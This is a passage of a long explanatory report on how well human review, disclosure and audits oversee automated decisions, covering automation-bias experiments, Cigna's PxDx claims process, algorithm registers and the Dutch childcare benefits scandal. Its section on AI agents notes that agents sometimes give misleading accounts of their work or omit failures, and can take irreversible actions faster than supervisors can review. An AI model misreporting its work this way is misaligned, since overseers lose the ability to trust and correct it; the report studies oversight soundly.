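Automation bias might lead a caseworker at the benefits agency to uphold a flag even when a payslip contradicts it. Human-factors researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to a planted-error test. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

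Another cause of weak review builds up over years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her idea as meaning that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in.

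A caseworker who used to investigate claims from the beginning knows what an honest but untidy claim looks like. After five years of approving flags, that caseworker may have lost that ability, and a new recruit may never develop it. A planted-error test in the first month would miss these problems, so the agency would have to repeat the test.

### What happens when a reliable system starts to fail

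*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) is a randomised study of whether physicians notice when a good AI system deteriorates. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

Participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier validation. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90 per cent in the first block of ten recordings, then fell to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent in the next three blocks. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

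Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and it is meant to stop people from using the AI's recommendation as their starting point.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 per cent of its errors. Guessing would have caught half. Cognitive forcing did not help. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52 per cent in the last block, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first.

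The cognitive-forcing group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. People in this group could still classify the sounds, but gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

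Doctors in a laboratory don't face the fatigue and time pressure of a hospital, which probably make errors even harder to catch. They also don't see the patient, whose other symptoms might have exposed a wrong recommendation. Because everyone went through the blocks in the same order, with mismatched images at the end, the study cannot show how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors. The results still give good reason to doubt that an individual reviewer will notice a failing system, even one that fails abruptly.

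### What happens when a system discriminates

Discrimination can be harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between two applicants for a job or a loan. Each professional made 12 choices, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed at adding numbers or repaying money.

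About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" one that took both into account. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

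The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system led to discrimination against women and Italians.

Participants often ignored the AI's advice, so automation bias does not explain the result well. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when people would benefit from doing so. An organisation could have cited frequent overrides as proof of vigorous oversight even though the system's bias was still changing whom its staff chose.

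Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why formal authority may not be enough. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Whether people and AI do better together

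The main benchmark for this research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In most of the experiments, a person made the final decision. The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

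People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose between set options, as a caseworker does with a flag. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a separate meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies with a similar pattern. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with AI beat both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than researchers had expected.

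The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
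| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also the ones who can tell when to trust the machine. The loss in the meta-analysis is relative to the AI alone, and in the hotel task people still did much better with the AI than without it. It therefore does not follow that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues conclude. The evidence suggests instead that a reviewer who is less accurate than the system will struggle to pick out its mistakes. This is a growing problem, because many AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments.

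Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, offers a possible reason. Participants in most of the experiments never learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better joint results in experiments that gave this feedback and worse results in those that didn't. Because this compares different studies, the feedback may not have caused the difference, but the pattern fits what the professionals in the Commission's study asked for.

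### When people do catch errors

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose reliance on staff discretion Green questioned. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied hotline workers who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's tool to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

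The reviewers were experienced, were making real decisions, and had heard the caller's allegations themselves, so they had information besides the score. The study shows that a reviewer with relevant knowledge and another source of information can do more than approve scores, though it does not show that these reviewers caught every wrong one.

An article in The Parliament Magazine also cites child-welfare staff as evidence that oversight can work, and adds that human operators have intervened when their autonomous cars got into danger. In the writers' own experiment, however, participants did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

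People can also add value because they make different mistakes from machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. But this benefit depends on keeping their answers separate. In the heart-sound study, participants formed their own answers, then abandoned many of the correct ones for the machine's wrong ones.

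Experience can also mislead reviewers, because their decisions affect what they see next. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. This happened regardless of the physicians' attitudes to AI. The benefits agency runs a similar risk if it counts every claimant who does not appeal as a fraud prevented, because its caseworkers would then see many of its 3,600 wrong accusations as successes.

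### Cigna's claims review

One well-documented case of alleged nominal review involves the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna claims process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether Cigna considers the test or treatment on a claim appropriate for the diagnosis. If not, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign the denial.

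Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The company also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

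PxDx appears to be a simple matching process, not a modern AI system. Cigna (2025), in its formal answer to a lawsuit, denies that it is an "algorithm". The doctors' position is still comparable to the caseworkers', because in both cases software picks out a claim and a person has to approve the adverse decision. Cigna's doctors had medical training and could refuse to sign, but if the former employees are right, the doctors lacked the time and information to know when to refuse.

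At least one of the denials was wrong. A patient claimed $350 for a vitamin D test, and Cigna's doctors rejected the claim twice. Cigna paid after an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was medically necessary. The company had estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could not rely on appeals to reveal most mistakes.

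Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete". In a public statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. The statement, as quoted in AIS Health's *News Briefs*, adds that Cigna automatically pays the "vast majority" of claims that go through the process. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anybody care.

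In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that they can do so quickly because the policies already reflect the medical evidence.

This defence is partly reasonable. Confirming that two codes do not match takes little time, and ProPublica's figures do not include the share of denials that were wrong. But a doctor who only confirms a mismatch has not judged whether the patient needed the test, and a denial on medical grounds implies that someone has made that judgment. Cigna could check its process by planting claims in which the codes do not match but the patient's file justifies the treatment. Doctors who never open the file would have no way to tell that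 these claims should be approved.

Policyholders sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed a claim for the unpaid benefits. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to plan members under federal benefits law and broke California's unfair competition law.

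More than three years after ProPublica's report, the court had not decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. Three of the six original plaintiffs stopped being plaintiffs in 2025, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed a fourth in August 2026. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the remaining plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

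### What AI agents change

A caseworker who reviews a flag has one output to check, but an AI agent works in many steps, and its supervisor may have to follow its plan, the tools it uses, the information it collects and the changes it makes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the agent often does all this faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished.

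Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some experienced software developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Reviewers can't safely rely on an agent's own report instead of checking its work, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did or leave out failures.

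Errors can also do more damage when the system acts by itself. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a small misreading by an agent can alter data, change permissions or start a process that nobody can reverse. A reviewer who finds the mistake an hour later may be too late to correct it.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to reviewing code written by agents. They argue that developers who leave the coding to agents become less familiar with the code they have to review, and that newcomers may never learn the skills that reviewing requires. Their position paper draws on research into several kinds of automation, including users' own reports, but does not measure how many errors supervisors of agents miss. The mechanisms are plausible, and some have been known for decades, but the size of their effects in everyday use of agents is much less certain.

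Suppose the benefits agency replaces its fraud model with an agent that gathers bank and employment records, compares them with the claim and drafts the accusation. If a caseworker has to approve ten steps in each of 20,000 cases a year, the agency needs 200,000 approvals. It could ask for a single approval at the end instead, but the caseworker would be judging a file the agent put together. If the agent had matched the claimant to a stranger's bank account at the start, the rest of the file might look consistent. A useful test would plant errors in the early steps as well as in the final accusation.

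### What a better catch rate would leave hidden

Suppose the agency gives its caseworkers more time and access to claimants' files, and they clear 80 per cent of the wrong flags instead of 40 per cent. The number of wrong accusations that stand would fall from 3,600 to 1,200 a year. That would spare 2,400 people, but the other 1,200 would receive the same letter as before, and a person would still have approved every flag. The agency could estimate how many errors remain by rechecking a sample of upheld flags. Unless it shared the result with somebody outside, no claimant, court or member of parliament could tell whether the number was 1,200 or 3,600.

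## Checking what is disclosed, and to whom

To check disclosure, a reader has to ask who receives the information and what that person or body can do with it. The benefits agency could truthfully claim to be open about its fraud model because it has published a description online, but that description doesn't help a caseworker judge a particular flag or a claimant learn why the payment stopped.

### Four audiences and what each needs

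| Audience | What it needs | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Reasons for the output, and how often such outputs are wrong | Look for evidence against the flag |
| The affected person | Notice that the agency used a system, and the facts that counted against them | Correct a mistake or appeal |
| The forum | Records, logs, test results and contracts | Test the agency's account and judge it |
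| The public | The system's existence, purpose and performance | Object to its use, or press a forum to act |

If the caseworker's screen shows that a flag is based on an outdated job record, the caseworker can ask the claimant for proof that the job ended. A regulator who saw the same screen would learn nothing about the 3,600 wrong accusations that caseworkers let stand each year. The regulator needs the results of rechecked cases and perhaps the contract, which would show whether the agency may test the provider's model. These documents wouldn't help the claimant, who needs to know about the job record before her appeal deadline.

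An outsider can check what each audience is told by asking the agency for a screenshot of what the caseworker sees, a sample decision letter, its latest report to a regulator and its public description of the system. If the agency can produce only the public description, it has told the public that the system exists but has not given caseworkers, people who receive decisions or the regulator the information they need.

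### Public algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public database of the systems that government bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). The UK followed in 2021 with its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing how and why a public body uses an algorithm. The Dutch national register dates from 2022.

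*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records collected in mid-2026. The US inventory had 3,611 entries, the Dutch register 1,507, Norway's 179, the UK's 133 and France's 120. These counts don't show which government uses the most AI, because the registers have different rules. For example, about 45 per cent of the American entries describe systems still in development, while 91 per cent of the Dutch ones describe systems in operation.

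Every register names the system and the organisation responsible for it, but few have fields for what a forum or an affected person would need. Only the American inventory has a field for appeals, only the Dutch and American registers have one for risks, and only the French and American ones have one for outside evaluation. Fields may also be left empty. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics that Das and Guha looked for, but agencies filled in only 55 per cent of its fields on average.

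*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the British entries as self-declared, without review or verification. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for their accuracy, and the scheme is based on government guidance and imposes no statutory duty. The benefits agency could therefore write "a caseworker reviews every flag" in such an entry. The statement would be true, but readers would have no reason to suspect that more than one in five of the flags caseworkers uphold are wrong.

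The Dutch register grew from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to a government letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In the letter, the state secretary decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being, and asked the government's internal auditor to check whether entries were accurate and complete.

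The auditor had reason to look for gaps. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use. But she also found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. A register can therefore improve an agency's conduct even if no outsider reads it, but this is a benefit of internal control rather than public accountability.

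The Dutch benefits agency was slow to use the algorithm register, though its childcare scandal had done much to create demand for one. By June 2025 it had identified 26 algorithms that affect people or organisations and had published five, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). The ministers blamed new development work and a shortage of staff, and postponed part of the publication until 2026.

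Requiring publication isn't enough to keep the public informed. Since February 2025, Australia has required government bodies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, researchers found that many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### Published assessments, notices and logs

Canada already makes federal agencies publish their impact assessments, and the AI Act will require public deployers to register a summary of theirs. An agency writes the assessment before using the system, so it contains predictions. If the benefits agency had predicted that caseworkers would catch most wrong flags, a forum could compare that prediction with the actual catch rate of 40 per cent. Without a later measurement, people reading the published assessment would still think that caseworkers catch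 most wrong flags.

Dutch policy on notifying affected individuals shows how a human reviewer can weaken the right to be told. In March 2025 the lower house asked the government to inform people whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The government replied that November, in a second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that the GDPR imposes no special duty to disclose risk selection if a person carries out a meaningful review before any decision with legal effect. Organisations must still give general information about their use of personal data, which they can do in a website privacy statement.

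Dutch administrative law goes further by requiring that a decision rest on sound reasons that the recipient can know. The government therefore accepts that if risk selection prompted a check that was followed by a decision, the decision letter must mention the selection. The state secretary would prefer letters to also explain the selection's role and link to the register. Telling each person why the system picked them is harder, because agencies would have to include details from the algorithm in their letters and explain them in simple language. The state secretary could not say whether that was feasible.

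A rule of this kind also leaves out anyone whom the system flags and a caseworker then clears. At the benefits agency, the 16,900 people whose flags caseworkers uphold would receive a notice. The other 3,100, of whom 2,400 were wrongly flagged, might never learn that they had been flagged. If the model flagged immigrants more often than other claimants, many of the people best placed to notice would not know it had flagged them.

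Event logs record what a system did and what its users did in response. An auditor could use the benefits agency's logs to check whether caseworkers had the time, information and authority to correct errors. The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months may be too short, because a claimant's appeal or a regulator's investigation can easily start later. Raw logs would be little use to the public, and publishing them would expose claimants' private information.

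### How record-keeping changes what overseers see

Keeping records of work can change that work. *Accountability Capture* develops this idea from Philip Agre, who in the 1990s described how organisations rearrange activities so that computers can track them. An organisation first divides an activity into units that it can record. It then changes its procedures and software to fit those units, and its staff adapt to being recorded.

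The benefits agency might record why caseworkers uphold flags by making them choose one of five listed reasons before they can close a case. A caseworker with a doubt that isn't on the list would pick the nearest reason. A regulator who later checked the records would find a reason for every case but no record of the doubt.

To see how far such effects occur in practice, the researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 worked for organisations that automatically recorded information about their systems. The most common reason, given by 74 per cent, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Only 31 per cent mentioned legal and regulatory compliance, and 47 per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve the performance of staff.

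More than half of the respondents (58) thought that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. Some described colleagues becoming more careful. But 23 had seen employees resist record-keeping or try to evade it. One reported that people had changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back "after audits are done". An auditor who saw only the altered records would not have known how the organisation actually performed.

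The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, and most had five years' experience or less. They described what they had noticed at work, and the researchers did not inspect any records. The survey is good evidence that these problems occur, but it cannot establish how common they are.

An outside body can guard against some of this by requiring software that preserves the original entry when someone changes it. It can also compare the weeks before an audit with an ordinary month, and check a sample of records against claimants' files. If the benefits agency used its logs to punish slow caseworkers, the regulator should expect them to find ways to look fast.

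### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state covers part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96 per cent for low-income ones. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, drawing heavily on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

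The developers built the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. It used several dozen risk factors, each of which could add points to an application's score. Part of the model was self-learning, so it could change how it worked without a programmer specifying the change. The tax authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant. They also suspended the benefits of parents the model had selected.

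One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government later argued that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rejects the argument, and it is hard to see how it could be right, since citizenship affected the score.

The civil servant reviewing an application had the power to label it fraudulent but received no information about why its score was high. The score could have been high because of an inconsistency in the paperwork or partly because the applicant was foreign. Without knowing which, the civil servant could not use that power well.

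Officials asked the selected parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit. Parents who asked what information was missing or wrong often got no answer. Some had made small administrative mistakes that they could have corrected, and others had done nothing wrong.

Politicians, journalists and oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about the model, or even about its existence. Parliament also did not receive an internal warning about the wider treatment of parents until 2020. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits agency, had written in a March 2017 memo that the agency had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

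### Which harms came from the model

The model influenced whom officials investigated and whose payments they suspended. Its use of citizenship put foreign parents at greater risk of both. But it did not determine how much parents had to repay, and the repayments caused much of the financial damage.

Those resulted from the law and from how officials and courts applied it. The authorities could reclaim everything and stop future benefits if a childcare contract lacked a signature or a parent paid their own contribution late. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Poorer families had received the most support and so often owed the most, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

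Another policy denied many parents time to pay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent had to repay the whole amount at once. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them a reason to pursue weak accusations. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

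Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched a database for applicants with that nationality and investigated all 6,047 of them.

If the developers had removed citizenship from the model, it would have treated foreign applicants more equally, but a parent with a missing signature could still have lost everything. Gentler repayment rules would have made each investigation less destructive, but the selection of people to investigate would still have been unfair. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which is a better summary than the common claim that an algorithm ruined tens of thousands of families.

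### Which forums acted, and when

| Body | What happened | Date | Years since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | Reported on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families | August 2017 | 4 |
| Data Protection Authority | Published its investigation into the use of nationality | July 2020 | 7 |
| Parliamentary committee | Found that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice | December 2020 | 7 |
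| Cabinet | Resigned | January 2021 | 8 |
| Data Protection Authority | Fined the tax authorities €2.75 million | December 2021 | 8 |
| Data Protection Authority | Fined them a further €3.7 million | April 2022 | 9 |
| Second parliamentary inquiry | Reported on failures across government, parliament and the courts | February 2024 | 11 |

The ombudsman acted first but could only make recommendations. His report concerned families affected by an investigation of a childminding agency, so it revealed the harsh treatment of parents but not the model. Four public advisory bodies, including the ombudsman's own office, had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.

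Parliament set up its first committee in July 2020, and the committee took only five months to report. Most of the delay came earlier, when the people who could have demanded answers had too little information to know what to ask.

The first fine was for using nationality in the model and in searches for organised fraud, and for storing data about dual nationality. The second concerned FSV, a separate blacklist on which the tax authorities recorded suspicions of fraud. It extended well beyond childcare benefits. The fines totalled €6.45 million, which one part of the state paid to another. The cabinet's resignation attracted far more attention, but an election was due two months later anyway, and the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government.

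### Compensation in 2026

After the committee's report, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent officials had wrongly accused of fraud. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all 69,000-plus applications, according to a progress report published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of Parliament. About 60 per cent of the parents it recognised as victims received the minimum and the rest received more, with an average of about €40,400, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). The total had passed €1.7 billion.

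Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. One route is through a foundation called SGH, which handles about 300 claims a month. It would have to handle at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). State secretary Sandra Palmen, whose memo her superiors had ignored in 2017, set up a task force to speed it up.

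In October 2026 the government sent Parliament a bill to set clearer steps and deadlines for the support municipalities give parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). Who counts as a victim also remains unsettled. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

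The compensation scheme may have made large errors in the other direction. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not reclaiming the money, which would total at least €600 million at €30,000 or more per parent.

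Dividing the total payments by the average payment suggests that the government has recognised roughly 42,000 parents. If NRC's sources are right, nearly half of them did not qualify. A high minimum payment meant parents did not have to prove their exact losses to an agency that had disbelieved them for years, so some overpayment was probably necessary to pay them quickly. The ignored warnings are harder to excuse, because Parliament again lacked information that officials already had.

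The state has resumed collecting debts that the recovery scheme did not cancel, such as those arising since 2021, from about 71,000 of the roughly 100,000 people for whom it had paused collection, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The agency has also begun sending decision letters that explain more fully how it calculated a benefit. This helps parents spot wrong figures, but the calculation does not explain why a system selected their application for a check.

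### Objections to disclosure

Government bodies and companies give four main reasons for keeping details secret. One is gaming. In its letter on notices, the Dutch government warns that fraudsters who know what a system looks for can change their behaviour to avoid it. It therefore allows agencies to leave sensitive indicators, or in some cases the whole algorithm, out of the register if they can justify the exception.

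This objection is reasonable for an indicator that people can easily change. If the benefits agency revealed that its model looks for claims just below a certain amount, fraudsters would claim a different amount. The objection is much weaker for citizenship, which a fraudster can't change to avoid being flagged. Error rates are also safe to publish, because knowing that 30 per cent of flags are wrong doesn't help anyone evade detection.

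Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as Northpointe and SCHUFA did when people asked how their scores worked. Some respondents to the *Accountability Capture* survey feared that leaked records would help competitors. A public agency can avoid much of this dispute by writing a regulator's right of access into the purchase contract.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold individual records, since logs can reveal a claimant's finances and a caseworker's every action. But deleting data can hide unfairness. *Accountability Capture* describes a British police force that deleted the images of people its facial recognition system had not matched. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system worked equally well for everyone.

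The remaining concern is security. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article about the British standard, describes efforts to balance openness against cyber threats. Details of how an agency hosts and connects its software could help an attacker, but saying what the software is for and how often it is wrong rarely would.

These are mostly arguments against telling the public, and a forum can still receive the information in confidence. The EU database already has a restricted section for policing and migration systems. The benefits agency could give a regulator its full list of indicators and the results of rechecked cases. The regulator could then publish the error rate, and whether the model flags foreign claimants more often, without revealing the indicators.

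Confidential disclosure still requires a recipient, however. According to another government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, Dutch justice bodies keep an internal record of algorithms where publication would damage criminal investigations. Keeping that record is not disclosure unless an outside body inspects it. An agency that claims to disclose in confidence should be able to say which forum received the material, when it last handed the material over, and what the forum did with it.

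## Judging whether an audit can be relied on

A regulator that receives the benefits agency's records still has to interpret them. The logs may cover 20,000 decisions, each of which looked reasonable to the caseworker who made it. An outside auditor can examine many of these decisions together, compare them with a stated standard, and find patterns that someone handling one case at a time would miss.

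### What a random sample can show

The agency's caseworkers uphold 16,900 flags a year. Of these, 3,600 are wrong, but nobody at the agency knows that number. An auditor who picks 400 of the upheld flags at random and investigates each claim again should expect to find about 85 wrong flags, an error rate of 21 per cent.

A different sample of 400 cases would give a slightly different error rate. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases checked. For a rate of 21 per cent in 400 cases, the margin is four percentage points. The auditor can therefore report that probably between 17 and 25 per cent of upheld flags are wrong, or roughly 2,900 to 4,200 a year. A caseworker may uphold several times as many flags as the auditor checks, but can't make this estimate because they never learn which ones were wrong.

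The estimate is valid only if every upheld flag had the same chance of selection. A manager who chose the files could leave out the embarrassing ones. Cases that went to appeal would also be a poor sample, because claimants who can prove their innocence are more likely to appeal.

The auditor also needs a reliable way to check whether each claim is true, using evidence other than the data that produced the flag. If the second investigation exposed only half of the wrong flags, the auditor would find about 43 and report an error rate of 11 per cent, give or take three points. That margin reflects only chance in the sampling, so its narrowness doesn't show that the checking was good.

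A sample large enough for the whole agency may be too small for one group of claimants. If 60 of the 400 people were immigrants, the margin of error for them would be about ten points. An auditor who wants to compare immigrants with other claimants has to plan for that before drawing the sample.

### Types of audit

In an internal audit, the organisation uses its own staff, but not those who built or run the system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outside firm. An independent audit comes from a body, such as a national audit office, that decides for itself what to examine and does not depend on the organisation for money.

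Internal auditors can often get records quickly, and managers may correct a problem sooner if they hear about it from colleagues, but managers can also suppress the report. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for a system of third-party audits of AI, so that checking does not depend on the organisations that build and use it.

Audits also differ in what they cover.

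| What the auditor examines | A question for the benefits agency | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Does it flag immigrants more often than other people with similar claims? | Caseworkers who uphold wrong flags |
| The whole decision process | How many people wrongly lose a payment after review? | Managers who know about the errors and do nothing |
| The organisation | Does anyone record errors, look for causes and correct them? | The number of wrong decisions |

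The fraud model could pass an audit even if the agency treated immigrants unfairly. If the model flagged immigrants and citizens at the same rate but caseworkers cleared citizens more readily, only an audit of the whole process would reveal the difference.

### What to ask about an audit

The first thing to check is who chose the auditor and who paid. An agency that picks its own auditor can avoid firms known for harsh reports, and a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, cites research on air quality that found false data from both third-party auditors and the companies they checked. A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing the auditor and charging the agency for the audit.

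An auditor's access to a system limits what they can find. With black-box access, an auditor can feed in cases and see the outputs, but can't look inside. At the benefits agency, the auditor could submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in citizenship and see whether the model treats them differently. This would catch a direct use of citizenship, but the auditor could easily miss an indirect one, such as extra points for sending money abroad, unless they thought to test for it.

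*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With the model's code, its list of risk factors and the data behind it, an auditor could look for the indirect factor rather than guess it. But how much access is enough depends on the question. To estimate the agency's error rate, an auditor needs case files and a way to reach claimants, and could manage without the code. The code alone would show exactly how the model works, but not how often its flags are wrong.

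The auditor also needs a standard to judge the results against. If the agency had promised parliament that no more than 5 per cent of upheld flags would be wrong, a rate of 21 per cent would be a clear failure. Without such a limit, the agency could publish the figure, call its process robust and continue as before.

The remaining questions are who receives the report and who must act on it. If it goes to a parliamentary committee, the committee can ask the agency to reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, and call the agency's director back if nothing has changed.

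### What New York City requires

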